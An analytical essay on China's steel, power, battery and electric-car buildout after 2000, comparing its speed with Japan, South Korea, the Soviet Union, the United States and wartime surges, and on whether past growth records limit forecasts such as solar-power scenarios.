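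The bureau's steel figures also miss most of the construction. They show 28.6 million tonnes of capacity completed in 2007, while the OECD's data show capacity rising by about 100 million tonnes. Most of the difference probably comes from small private mills, projects without permits and expansions of existing furnaces, which were likely quicker to build than the projects the bureau recorded.

### Iron ore

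China could build furnaces faster than it could find ore for them. Chinese ore contains about 33% iron, compared with 62% for Australian ore, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. Most Chinese ore also lies far from the coastal mills. Each tonne of Chinese steel needed about 1.7 tonnes of ore and more than half a tonne of coking coal. Imports rose from about a tenth of China's ore supply in the late 1980s to more than half by 2010, and over 80% of them came from Australia, Brazil and India.

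China's iron ore imports grew from about 70 million tonnes in 2000 to 952 million in 2015 and 1,024 million in 2016, according to SMM's *China's iron ore purchases touch all-time record high in 2016*. They doubled every four years from 2000 to 2015, growing faster than steel output. Australian iron ore production rose from 170 million tonnes to more than 650 million over the same period, a doubling time of almost eight years, according to Port Jackson Partners' *Iron ore* (2015).

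Iron ore prices rose steeply because mining companies needed years to open new pits and build the railways and ports to serve them. Ore delivered to China cost about $30 a tonne in 2003 and about $190 at its peak in February 2011. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Boom in the Prices of Steel-making Commodities* (2010) links the 2010 surge to the rebound in steel production, which the Chinese government's infrastructure spending had helped. The price then fell by more than 65% by early 2015, according to the bank's *The Effects of Changes in Iron Ore Prices* (2015), partly because the new low-cost mines had opened.

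Expensive ore took much of the steelmakers' profit. Asian Metal's *Chinese iron and steel industry earned 85 billion Yuan in 2010* (2011) reports that higher prices added about 175 billion yuan to the industry's imported ore costs that year, roughly twice its total profit. Steel output still grew by about 10% in both 2010 and 2011, when ore was near its most expensive, so the ore shortage raised steelmakers' costs but didn't stop output from growing.

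High prices also kept poor Chinese mines open. When prices fell in 2012, some of these mines cut production to about 60% of capacity, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *China's Steel and Iron Ore Sector* (2012). Cheap foreign ore replaced domestic ore, so imports kept rising. Mining Weekly reports that China imported 9% more ore in the last quarter of 2015, while its steel production was declining.

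### Who bought the steel

Construction used 54% of China's steel in 2008, machinery 18%, cars 6% and home appliances 2%, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. Most steel demand therefore came from investment, so steel output grew faster than the economy while the investment rate was rising.

Infrastructure took a growing share after 2008. The statistics bureau's tables show that China completed 956 kilometres of railway in 2007 and 5,598 kilometres in 2009. By the mid-2010s it had about 70,000 miles of motorway, almost 50% more than the United States, according to Fortier and Wen.

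Exports mattered more to China's economy as a whole than to its steel mills directly. Its exports of manufactured goods grew rapidly after it joined the World Trade Organization, and the factories making those goods needed buildings and machines, which use steel. Mills exported steel mainly when buyers at home were scarce. China became a net exporter of steel in 2006, but foreign demand then proved unreliable. Yu and Yang (2017) report in *China's Steel Industry* that the country's steel exports fell by 51.8% in the year to the first quarter of 2009.

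### What limited growth at each stage

Until about 2005, steel mills could sell everything they made, and growth depended on how fast firms could add furnaces and find power to run them. In 2003 China imported about 37 million tonnes of finished steel and exported only 7 million, so it clearly had too few mills. SteelOrbis' *China restricts unauthorized steel mills* (2004) describes shortages of coal, transport and electricity, and the government closed unlicensed mills partly to ease these shortages.

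China had enough industrial plant from about 2005 to 2011, and enough electricity by 2006. Ore was the scarce input, and foreign miners kept much of the money that Chinese firms could otherwise have spent on new capacity.

After 2011, demand limited the growth of China's steel output. Firms built more steelworks than anyone needed and could have built still more. The slow growth is therefore poor evidence of how fast China could have expanded its steel industry if buyers had wanted more steel.

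### The 2008 stimulus and overcapacity

Steel output grew by only 4.6% in 2008 as the financial crisis cut demand. That November the government announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, about an eighth of a year's national output, mostly for infrastructure and housing. Banks lent 9.6 trillion yuan in 2009, about twice as much as the year before, and steel output grew by 12.6%.

In 2009 planners were already naming steel, cement, plate glass, coal chemicals, polysilicon and wind power as industries with surplus capacity, according to Industrial Info Resources, and Baosteel moved to suspend its Zhanjiang project. Builders still started work on 618 million tonnes of cement capacity that year, up from 386 million in 2007. Recorded steel starts, however, fell by half, to 19 million tonnes.

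The stimulus ended in late 2010, and the government restricted home purchases and loans to developers. The Reserve Bank of Australia reports that demand for steel slowed from early 2011 while mills kept producing, so stocks piled up. Blast furnaces are hard to switch off because they can explode while cooling and take a long time to restart. Owners also feared losing customers if demand recovered, and for a decade they had seen demand always catch up with new capacity.

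By December 2011 the steel industry's association put capacity at 850 million tonnes, compared with 2011 output of about 680 million. Packard puts capacity at about 700 million tonnes in 2009 and 976 million in 2013. The OECD's totals are higher, reaching 1,110 million at the end of 2013, but in both series capacity grew far faster than sales.

Steel profits had almost disappeared by 2013. In 2010 steelmakers' margin was 3.5% of sales, the lowest of any industry, against an average of 6%, according to Asian Metal's *China's steel industry profit margin only 3.5% this year* (2010). In the first half of 2013, Packard reports, mills earned 0.43 yuan per tonne. At that rate, a plant costing 2,500 yuan per tonne would take almost 6,000 years to pay for itself.

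Returns on capital also fell sharply across the economy after 2008. In 2006 the economists Chong-En Bai, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Yingyi Qian estimated that capital in China had earned a steady 20% a year since 1998, despite a very high investment rate. China invested about 2.7 yuan for each yuan of extra yearly output in 2007 and about 6 yuan in 2015. Part of the increase came from weak demand, which left factories idle. The rest came from building less useful roads, flats and plants than before, and from having fewer foreign techniques left to adopt.

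In December 2015 Chinese mills were exporting hot-rolled coil, a standard sheet product, for $267 a tonne, according to CRU, a metals consultancy. Large mills lost about 65 billion yuan that year, and steel output fell for the first time since the boom began. Shougang had still begun the second phase of its Caofeidian steelworks that August. According to Steel Technology, it was one of several large projects that officials had approved during the commodity boom.

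### Closures from 2016 and the property slump

In February 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered the steel industry to close 100 to 150 million tonnes of capacity within five years. Officials expected about 500,000 steelworkers and 1.3 million coal miners to lose their jobs, and set aside 100 billion yuan to help them. CRU argued that closing 150 million tonnes would not be enough to make the industry viable, and that the government should also act against illegal induction furnaces. The government did so in 2017, and in 2018 officials announced that the industry had met its target.

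Many of the closed plants had already been idle, so capacity in use fell by much less than the official closure total. The closures also did little to slow construction. Firms could build new plants if they retired a larger amount of old capacity, and provincial governments approved 425.9 million tonnes of new steelmaking capacity between 2017 and the middle of 2023 (CREA, 2023). That is about 65 million tonnes a year, or three-quarters of the yearly net additions at the height of the boom, even though total capacity was no longer growing. In 2024 China still had 46% of the world's steel capacity, according to the OECD's *Growing global steel excess capacity threatens the viability of the global steel*.

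Steel output recovered after the closures and passed one billion tonnes in 2020, largely because of a property boom. In August of that year the government limited how much property developers could borrow. Evergrande, one of the largest, defaulted in December 2021, and by 2024 builders were starting about two-thirds less floor space than in 2020.

Tian, Wright and Feng (2026), in *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth*, estimate that final demand from property and housing construction fell from 21.1 trillion yuan in 2023 to 15.5 trillion in 2025. Steel products and cement were among the five supplying industries that lost the most sales. Electric cars, batteries, AI and robotics together grew by more than solar shrank, but as a share of the economy, the older industries' loss was about six times the new industries' combined gain. Some of the 2025 figures are projections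 from industry data, but the gap is so wide that even large errors would not close it.

Mills have tried to replace those buyers with foreign ones, but exports have not grown enough to keep output from falling. Chinese steel exports reached 118.2 million tonnes in 2024, according to the OECD, above their previous peak in 2015 and 2016.

### Deaths, pollution and emissions

Coal supplied most of the energy for the buildout. By official counts, almost 60,000 people died in Chinese coal mines between 2000 and 2015, including 6,995 in 2002, the worst year. Most died in small mines, where safety equipment was poor. Owners of these mines had reasons to hide accidents, so the true number is probably higher. Deaths per million tonnes of coal fell from about five in 2002 to 0.16 in 2015, after the government closed thousands of small mines.

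Air pollution killed far more people. The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates causes of death worldwide, attributed about 1.1 million deaths in China in 2015 to fine particles in outdoor air. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Health Effects Institute, an American research body, estimated that burning coal caused 366,000 deaths in 2013, including about 155,000 from industry and about 87,000 from power stations. Such estimates could be off by a third or more because they depend on assumptions about how the risk rises at high levels of pollution.

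Local governments often failed to enforce pollution rules, for the same reasons they had welcomed the mills. Knowledge at Wharton reports that many small mills in Hebei, the largest steelmaking province, shut during the day as ordered but ran at night. Cleaner equipment would have added to the cost of each tonne of capacity, so the industry grew quickly partly because it left that equipment out.

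China's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 3.6 billion tonnes in 2000 to about 9.9 billion in 2015, doubling in a little over ten years. China accounted for about three-fifths of the global increase over that period. By 2014 it was burning almost as much coal as all other countries combined, according to Fortier and Wen. Emissions from steelmaking fell in 2025, but CREA's *Reclaiming credibility in China's steel industry* (2026) attributes this to falling demand rather than to cleaner production methods.

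## Was this the fastest industrial expansion in peacetime?

No country comes first on every measure of speed. "Fastest" can mean the most tonnes added each year or the shortest doubling time. A fair comparison of doubling times should account for each industry's starting size.

The historian Adam Tooze argues that nothing on record compares with China's recent growth in scale or speed. In *Modern growth surges*, he cites a calculation by the economist Branko Milanović, who multiplies each country's rise in income per person by its average population. China's income per person grew by 8.1% a year from 1978 to 2022, a 31-fold rise, and its population averaged 1.23 billion, so its score is 38 billion. Japan's income per person grew by 7.1% a year from 1952 to 1991, and its population averaged 105 million. Milanović puts Japan's score at 1.9 billion, although his growth rate implies about 1.5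 billion.

Most of that gap comes from population. China had twelve times as many people as Japan, but its income per person grew by only about twice the multiple that Japan's did, over a period five years longer. By Tooze's figures, China added $25.3 trillion to its yearly GDP in 2011 prices, compared with $3.5 trillion for Japan and $0.74 trillion for the United States between 1865 and 1914. But the American expansion made up about 30% of world growth at the time, compared with roughly a quarter for China's. These figures are much stronger evidence of scale than of speed. Steel records allow a cleaner test because they are in tonnes and go back to the nineteenth century.

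### Steel in five countries

In the table, the American figure for 1870 comes from the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Steel Ingots and Castings Production for United States*. The figures for Japan in 1950 and 1955 and the Soviet Union in 1950 come from UNIDO's *World Production of Iron Ore (1950-1963)*, which also covers steel. Both sources use long tons, converted here to tonnes (one long ton is 1.016 tonnes). The Soviet figure for 1965 comes from *Industrialization in China* (Brandt, Ma and Rawski, 2016), and the others are official national totals.

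| Country and window | Start (million tonnes) | End (million tonnes) | Added per year (million tonnes) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1870 to 1910 | 0.07 | 26.5 | 0.7 | 4.7 years |
| United States, 1880 to 1910 | 1.3 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 6.8 years |
| Soviet Union, 1928 to 1940 | 4.3 | 18.3 | 1.2 | 5.7 years |
| Soviet Union, 1950 to 1965 | 27.3 | 91.0 | 4.2 | 8.6 years |
| Japan, 1950 to 1973 | 4.8 | 119.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 years |
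| Japan, 1955 to 1970 | 9.4 | 93.3 | 5.6 | 4.5 years |
| South Korea, 1970 to 1990 | 0.5 | 23.1 | 1.1 | 3.6 years |
| South Korea, 1980 to 1990 | 8.6 | 23.1 | 1.5 | 7.0 years |
| China, 2000 to 2015 | 127.2 | 803.8 | 45.1 | 5.6 years |
| China, 2000 to 2007 | 127.2 | 489.7 | 51.8 | 3.6 years |

### Tonnes added

China added about eight times as much steel output per year as Japan did at its fastest. Japan's yearly output rose by 84 million tonnes between 1955 and 1970, and China's probably rose by 72 to 83 million in 2005 alone. The largest one-year gain in UNIDO's tables is 26 million tonnes, in the United States in 1955, when mills restarted furnaces that a recession had idled the year before.

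China also accounted for about 87% of the growth in world steel output between 2000 and 2015. Japan accounted for about 22% of the growth between 1950 and 1970, when world output rose from 189 to 595 million tonnes, according to the World Steel Association.

The American boom comes closer to China's when each is measured against world steel output at the time. The United States added about 21 million tonnes of yearly output between 1900 and 1913, or three-quarters of the 28 million tonnes the world made in 1900. China's buildout added the equivalent of four-fifths of world output in 2000. Part of China's lead in tonnes therefore reflects its later start. By 2000, engineers had much larger furnaces to copy, and miners and shipping lines could supply far more ore.

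### Doubling times

Japan's steel output doubled faster than China's and kept doubling for longer. It doubled every 5.0 years over the 23 years to 1973, while China's doubled every 6.5 years over the 23 years to 2013.

Postwar recovery explains little of how fast Japan's steel output grew. Japanese mills made almost no steel at the end of the war, so some of the growth in the early 1950s was rebuilding. But output passed its wartime peak of about 7.7 million tonnes in 1953, then doubled every five years until 1973.

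Pig iron output grew faster in postwar Japan than in China between 2000 and 2015. *Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR 1972* (1972), East Germany's statistical yearbook, puts Japanese output at 2.3 million tonnes in 1950 and 69.7 million in 1970, a doubling time of 4.1 years. Chinese output doubled about every 6.3 years.

Growth at that pace surprised the Japanese too. Resources' *Steel Is Where You Make It in Japan*, written when Japan's steel output had just reached 41 million tonnes and passed Germany's, reported that the Japanese expected to use 440 kilograms of steel per person by 1970. They used well over 600 kilograms per person that year.

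China compares better over short periods. Its doubling time was 3.6 years in its best seven years, 2000 to 2007, compared with 3.7 to 3.8 years in Japan's best seven, 1954 to 1961. Given the errors in the Chinese figures, that difference is too small to show which country was faster.

South Korea has the shortest doubling time in the table, but its base was tiny. In 1970 it made less than half a million tonnes of steel. That April, work began at Pohang on its first large integrated steelworks, with Japanese money and equipment. The plant started up in mid-1973 with a capacity of about a million tonnes, tripling the national total. After 1980, from a base of 8.6 million tonnes, output doubled only every seven years.

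American steel grew from an even smaller base. American mills made 70,000 tonnes in 1870, as much as Caofeidian can make in under three days. Railways then mostly used wrought iron, a softer metal that workers refined from pig iron by hand. Much of the new steel replaced wrought iron, so steel output could double much faster than output of pig iron, the raw material for both. American pig iron output rose from about 1.7 million tonnes in 1870 to 27.7 million in 1910, doubling about every ten years.

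The Soviet Union's prewar doubling time of 5.7 years is almost the same as China's, but the growth was uneven. Steel output rose only from 4.3 to 5.9 million tonnes during the first five-year plan, between 1928 and 1932. It then tripled in five years, to 17.7 million in 1937, a doubling time of 3.2 years. Much of the delay was probably due to the time it took to build steelworks. The government started work on the American-designed Magnitogorsk steelworks in 1929, and the first furnace began producing in early 1932. The plan also relied on forced labour and deported peasants, so this was a peacetime expansion only in the sense that the country was not at war.

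Soviet steel output also doubled quickly after 1945, from 12.3 million tonnes to 27.3 million in 1950. But it had been 18.3 million before the German invasion, so much of the growth came from repairing damaged plants. From 1950 to 1965, output doubled every 8.6 years.

China itself has the shortest doubling time of any large producer in UNIDO's tables. Its output rose from 5.3 to 16.8 million tonnes between 1957 and 1960, a doubling time of 1.8 years. It then fell by more than half in two years, when the Great Leap Forward collapsed.

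### Electricity, cement and industry as a whole

Brandt and colleagues also compare electricity and cement. The table uses their figures for 13-year windows in which each country was growing quickly. Their Chinese data end in 2008, so China's window starts in 1995.

| Country and window | Steel doubling time | Cement doubling time | Electricity doubling time | Electricity added (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
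| China, 1995 to 2008 | 5.4 years | 8.2 years | 7.2 years | 2,489 |
| Japan, 1952 to 1965 | 5.2 years | 7.0 years | 7.3 years | 128 |
| Soviet Union, 1952 to 1965 | 9.3 years | 5.5 years | 6.2 years | 388 |

The last column is the increase in yearly generation over the whole period. China added more than six times as much as the Soviet Union, but Soviet generation and cement output both doubled faster than China's. Japan's cement output also doubled faster than China's, and its electricity generation doubled at the same pace.

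The window slightly understates China's growth relative to its rivals, because it includes the slow late 1990s and leaves out the years after 2008. Between 2000 and 2007, China's electricity generation doubled every 5.6 years, faster than the Soviet figure in the table. Soviet generation had grown even faster earlier, doubling every 3.7 years as official output rose from 5 TWh in 1928 to 48 TWh in 1940, but from a very small base.

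Brandt and colleagues estimate that Chinese industry as a whole grew 13.8% a year from 1995 to 2008, and Japanese industry 14.3% a year from 1952 to 1965. At those rates, industry doubles in 5.4 and 5.2 years. In their comparison of China, Japan, India and Russia, Japan's boom is the only period in which another country grew faster than China.

The two rates measure slightly different things. China's is based on gross output, the value of everything factories sell, including parts they sell to each other. Gross output can rise because firms buy more parts from suppliers, even if the economy makes no more finished goods, so a gap of half a percentage point between the two rates is too small to mean much.

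### Starting from a similar size

China is the only country to have doubled its steel output from a base of 127 million tonnes. US output first exceeded that level in 1969 and peaked in 1973 at 136.5 million tonnes (150.5 million short tons), according to *The Evolution of US Steel Production* (Wright, 2014). Soviet output peaked at about 163 million tonnes in 1988.

Japan never reached that base. Its highest crude steel output since 2000 was 121.5 million tonnes, in 2007 (Nippon Steel, 2023). In 2025 it made 80.7 million tonnes, its lowest output since 1968 (Mysteel, *Japan's 2025 crude steel output plunges to 57-year low*, 2026).

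India may become the second country to double its output from about 125 million tonnes a year, the amount it made in 2022. It made 87 million tonnes in the first half of 2026, up 7.1% on a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). If growth continues at that rate, the doubling will take about nine years, until 2031, compared with three years and eight months for China.

Electricity generation gives a similar result. The United States generated about 1,060 TWh in 1965, close to China's 1,007 TWh in 1995. Over the next 13 years, US generation rose to about 2,210 TWh, a doubling time of 12.2 years, while China's doubling time was 7.2 years.

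But China was poor in 2000 and still needed most of its roads, flats and machines, whereas the United States had already built most of what it needed by 1969. Matching countries by total steel output therefore compares a country near the start of its industrialisation with one near the end. This method is also misleading at lower levels of output. Japan's steel output rose from 12 million tonnes in 1958 to 93 million in 1970. China made 12 million tonnes in 1965 but took until 1995 to reach 95 million, because it spent much of that time under central planning.

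It is fairer to compare countries from the same starting level of output per person. China made about 100 kilograms of steel per person in 2000. The other four countries passed that level at different dates, and the table shows each country's level 15 years later.

| Country | Year at about 100 kg per person | Output per person 15 years later | Doubling time of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1955 | 900 kg | 4.5 years |
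| South Korea | 1976 | 600 kg | 5.2 years |
| China | 2000 | 580 kg | 5.6 years |
| Soviet Union | 1948 | 360 kg | 7.1 years |
| United States | 1897 | 330 kg | 7.1 years |

On this measure China grew at about the same pace as South Korea and more slowly than Japan. Exports helped both of those countries. Resources describes Japan as the second-largest steel exporter in the mid-1960s, and Japanese mills exported about a fifth of their output by 1970. China was too large to rely on foreign buyers to that extent. To match Japan's 900 kilograms per person, China would have had to make more than 1.2 billion tonnes of steel in 2015, when all other countries together used only about 900 million.

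Japan's boom was faster than China's, even though China's was the last of the three Asian booms and could copy techniques that the earlier two had proved. This suggests that access to later techniques matters less than how much a country invests and whether it can sell the output. China's size may also have slowed it, because its mills pushed up the world price of ore much more than Japan's smaller purchases had.

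### Wartime production

Factories have doubled their output much faster in wartime, but mostly for weapons. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, compiles multipliers for several wartime surges. A multiplier of 2 means factories made twice as much as in the year before. The last column converts the wartime multipliers into doubling times.

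| Product | Yearly multiplier before the surge | Yearly multiplier during the surge | Doubling time during the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| American tanks | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a sudden jump in demand raised the yearly multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The planes and tanks in the table span that range. Their cases also include artillery shells for Ukraine. While at peace themselves, America and Europe went from making shells at a flat rate to multiplying output by 1.7 a year, a doubling time of 16 months.

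Tank and aircraft makers expanded so quickly because they took over existing factories. American companies made about 3.8 million cars in 1941, and the government stopped civilian car production in February 1942. The carmakers then had idle buildings, machine tools and trained workers. Some weapons plants were new, including Chrysler's tank factory near Detroit, but the companies equipped and staffed them from an industry that was already the world's largest.

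Weapons also needed little of the country's steel. American factories made about 29,500 tanks in 1943. At 30 tonnes each, they weighed under 900,000 tonnes in total, about 1% of that year's steel output. Tank production could therefore grow many times over before it needed new blast furnaces.

American steelmaking capacity grew more slowly from 1914 to 1919 than Chinese capacity did from 2000 to 2015. According to FRED's *Steel Ingot Capacity for United States*, American capacity rose from 38.7 million tonnes at the start of 1914 to 53.7 million at the start of 1919, a doubling time of 10.6 years. Even at the 10.8% growth of 1915, its fastest year, capacity would have taken 6.7 years to double, compared with roughly five years for Chinese capacity.

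American steel capacity grew even more slowly in the Second World War, from about 74 million tonnes at the start of 1940 to about 87 million at the start of 1945. At that rate, doubling would have taken 22 years. Output grew much faster, from 28.8 million tonnes in 1938 to 80.6 million in 1943. It doubled every 3.4 years on average, which matches China's best five years. But the Depression had left more than half of American furnaces idle in 1938, and most of the growth came from restarting them.

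Soviet production of weapons and steel also diverged. Steel output fell from 18.3 million tonnes in 1940 to about 8 million in 1942, after Germany captured much of the country's industrial south. Tank production still rose sharply because planners gave tank factories priority for the remaining steel.

Synthetic rubber is the best wartime evidence on how fast new heavy industry can be built. When Japan cut off America's supply of natural rubber, the United States had almost no factories that could make a substitute. American production rose from about 8,000 tonnes in 1941 to about 750,000 in 1944, in new chemical plants that the government paid for. However, those plants drew their raw materials from existing oil refineries and alcohol distilleries, and their 1944 output weighed only about 1% as much as the country's steel. Denain and Rivière note that building the industry took four years,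 even with large sums of public money and wartime urgency.

### Batteries and electric cars

Two Chinese industries have doubled much faster since 2015 than steel, cement or power did before then. The figures below are counts by Chinese industry associations. The electric car figures include plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, and a small number of buses and trucks.

| Industry and window | Start | End | Doubling time |
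|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars, 2015 to 2020 | 0.34 million | 1.37 million | 2.5 years |
| Electric cars, 2020 to 2025 | 1.37 million | 16.6 million | 1.4 years |
| Batteries, 2020 to 2025 | 83 GWh | 1,756 GWh | 1.1 years |
| Batteries, 2023 to 2025 | 778 GWh | 1,756 GWh | 1.7 years |
| All motor vehicles, 2000 to 2015 | 2.1 million | 24.5 million | 4.2 years |
| All motor vehicles, 2020 to 2025 | 25.2 million | 34.5 million | 11 years |

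A gigawatt-hour (GWh) of batteries is enough for roughly 15,000 to 20,000 electric cars. The 2020 battery figure covers only vehicle batteries, while the later figures also include grid storage batteries. Adding a reasonable estimate for grid batteries to the 2020 figure lengthens the doubling time from 1.1 to about 1.2 years.

Over the past five years, both industries doubled faster than solar module output, which took about 2.2 years to double. Solar cells still hold the record over the longer period from 2000 to 2015, but they started from almost nothing, whereas China was already the world's largest battery maker in 2020.

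Electric cars partly repeat the wartime pattern, because they replaced another product. Between 2020 and 2025, China's annual output of electric cars rose by about 15 million, while its annual output of other vehicles fell by about 6 million. Suppliers of steel, glass, tyres and seats could keep selling to the same industry, and some carmakers converted petrol-car plants to make electric cars. Total vehicle output grew at a far lower percentage rate than between 2000 and 2015, when carmakers had to build most of their factories from scratch.

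Carmakers can also build new factories quickly. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Caofeidian's first blast furnace took 26 months.

Battery makers had no old industry to convert, so their growth is better evidence of how fast firms can build new plants. But batteries are light and valuable. All the cells China made in 2025 weighed roughly 10 million tonnes, about 1% as much as its steel. Sales have also grown much less in yuan than in gigawatt-hours. Cells sold for very roughly 0.9 yuan per watt-hour in 2022, when lithium was scarce, and 0.35 yuan in 2025. At those prices, sales rose from about 490 billion yuan to about 610 billion, a doubling time of about nine years. Even so, battery makers now sell almost twice as much, in yuan, as Chinese steelmakers did in 2000.

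### The verdict on each test

Measured by output added per year, China's buildout was the largest in peacetime. It added steel output about eight times as fast as Japan, its nearest rival, and electricity more than six times as fast as the Soviet Union. Errors in Chinese statistics are far too small to change this ranking.

China's buildout was not the fastest. Japan's steel industry doubled every five years for more than two decades, and South Korea's doubled even faster, though from a small base. China's best seven years only matched Japan's.

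No other country has doubled its steel output from a base as large as China's in 2000, and India is on course to take more than twice as long. Starting from the same steel output per person as China, Japan doubled its output faster and South Korea about as fast. Output per person better indicates how much a country has left to build, while total output matters more when growth depends on supplies from the rest of the world, such as iron ore.

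## Does a past record limit what can happen next?

Some forecasters treat a speed record such as China's as a rough ceiling, because many governments and firms have wanted to build heavy industry quickly, and if none of them doubled a large industrial sector much faster than every four or five years, there is probably a reason. Others treat the record only as proof that such speed is possible, since it shows what one set of people did with the prices and motives they had, and other people might go faster.

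Climate researchers have argued about the same question for more than a decade. They use computer models to produce scenarios, which are paths the world's energy system could take while limiting global warming. Many scenarios need wind, solar or nuclear power to grow very quickly. Researchers judge whether that growth is feasible by comparing it with how fast energy technologies grew in the past.

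### How researchers scale past growth

A technology can add more gigawatts today than in 1970 simply because the world uses more energy, so researchers divide growth by the size of the market. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012), in *Future capacity growth of energy technologies*, did this for eight technologies, including coal power, oil refineries, cars and low-energy light bulbs. They fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the total capacity of each:

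y = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Δt = ln 81 / b

Here y is capacity in year t, K is the ceiling that capacity approaches, b is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the year of fastest growth. Δt is the number of years capacity takes to rise from 10% to 90% of K. Early on, capacity doubles every ln 2 / b years, so Δt is about 6.3 times the initial doubling time. Worldwide, nuclear power had the shortest Δt, 19 years, and cars had the longest, 64 years, which imply initial doubling times of 3 and 10 years respectively.

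Wilson and colleagues then divided each ceiling by total energy use in the year of fastest growth. On this scale, technologies that grew larger also took longer to grow, and a single trend line explained 84% of the variation among the eight technologies. When they did the same for eight scenarios from a widely used energy model, growth was slower than the historical pattern. Nuclear power took more than 85 years to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in every scenario, compared with 19 years in the past. One explanation they offered was that modellers had set overly strict limits on growth.

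The study's historical benchmark was probably too slow as well. Its method only works once growth has begun to level off, so it had to leave out technologies that were still growing exponentially, including solar power. Eight cases is also a small sample, and the gap between scenarios and history narrowed when the comparison covered only power stations.

Other researchers have proposed firmer limits. According to Wilson and colleagues, Kramer and Haigh argued in 2009 that a new energy technology grows by about 26% a year for two decades, until it supplies about 1% of the world's energy, and then grows by a constant amount each year. Solar broke both parts of this rule. It grew by more than 40% a year for three decades, and its yearly additions have risen five- or sixfold since it reached 1% around 2019, measured by the fuel it replaces.

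In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power* (2021), Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that climate scenarios are too fast. They measured how much electricity wind or solar added per year in each country when it was growing fastest, as a share of the country's total supply. The typical peak was 0.8% a year for onshore wind and 0.6% for solar. Half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C need solar to add more than 1.4% of total supply a year worldwide.

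*Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?*, a Breakthrough Institute article by the same researchers, reports that only small countries had much higher peaks, such as 2.6% for wind in Ireland and 1.8% for solar in Chile. Large countries rarely exceeded Britain's 1.5% for wind or Japan's 1.1% for solar. According to Chalmers' *Expansion of wind and solar power too slow to stop climate change*, Cherp suggested that there may be natural limits to how fast these technologies can expand.

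The two studies disagree partly because they examined different scenarios and partly because Wilson's team measured how long growth took, while Cherp's team measured its peak rate. On a logistic curve, the peak rate is K × b / 4, or about 1.1 × K / Δt. Solar growth therefore peaks at about 1.1% of supply a year both in a country that takes 20 years to approach a ceiling of 20% and in one that takes 10 years to approach a ceiling of 10%.

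This may also explain why the two teams disagree about latecomers. Wilson and colleagues write that countries that adopt a technology later tend to grow faster but level off lower. Cherp's team found that latecomers did not have higher peak growth rates, and thought that poorer economic and political conditions cancelled out the benefit of learning from others. Both findings can be true if a latecomer's ceiling falls in proportion to the time it takes to reach it.

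Scaling by world output also narrows the gap between China's steel boom and Japan's. Between 2000 and 2015, China's annual output grew each year by about ten times as many tonnes as Japan's did between 1950 and 1970. As a share of average world output in each period, China's yearly increase was 3.6%, about three times Japan's 1.1%.

### Objections to using past peaks as limits

Critics of these limits argue that solar panels should spread faster than large power stations because they are small, standard products that factories can make in huge numbers. Cherp's team replied that electricity generation from solar had not grown faster than from wind, even though wind turbines are much larger machines.

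Stronger evidence against the limits came a few years later. China's solar stations generated about 250 TWh more in 2024 than in 2023, an increase equal to about 2.5% of the country's electricity. That is more than double the 1.1% that was about the highest for a large country in Cherp's study. A single year is a less reliable measure than the peak of a fitted curve, but the gap is large.

Jewell and Cherp have since revised their account of how growth slows. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) found that wind and solar power in many countries grow in several bursts, often after a change in government policy. In Australia, China, Greece and the Netherlands, wind or solar power grew faster after the first burst than during it, so a researcher who measured the first peak in one of those countries would have mistaken it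 for the maximum.

### How solar forecasts fared

Official forecasts of solar power have been badly wrong. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a yearly outlook that governments use in planning. The table gives figures from the central scenario of its 2010 outlook (IEA, 2010) and from its 2012 and 2018 outlooks as reported by pv magazine, with the 2018 figures taken from *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). It also includes the US government's forecast from the EIA's *International Energy Outlook 2016* (2016).

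| Forecast | What it covered | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2010 | World capacity in 2025 | 197 GW | about 2,900 GW |
| IEA, 2010 | China's capacity in 2025 | 30 GW | about 1,460 GW |
| IEA, 2012 | World capacity in 2035 | just over 600 GW | passed around 2019 |
| EIA, 2016 | World capacity in 2020 | 293 GW | about 750 GW |
| EIA, 2016 | World capacity in 2025 | 364 GW | about 2,900 GW |
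| IEA, 2018 | World additions per year by 2035 | 90 GW | 600 to 700 GW in 2025 |

Estimates of world solar capacity at the end of 2025 range from about 2,800 GW, the IEA's figure in PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026), to about 3,000 GW from IEA-PVPS, which also supplied the Chinese figure. The forecasts were all wrong by far more than the difference between these estimates. In 2025 alone, China installed more than ten times as much solar as the IEA had expected the country to have in total by then. The EIA's forecast for 2020 was out of date almost immediately, since the world had about 300 GW by the end of 2016.

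The IEA's 2010 figures implied that world capacity would double every 4.6 years between 2008 and 2025, but it doubled every 2.2 years. The IEA's central scenario assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and carry out announced ones cautiously, so it was not strictly a prediction. Part of the error came from governments adopting stronger policies.

For years, the IEA underestimated the growth of solar installations. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year as installations grew, then projected that yearly installations would stay about the same. The agency treated the latest year's record as close to the most the world would install in a year.

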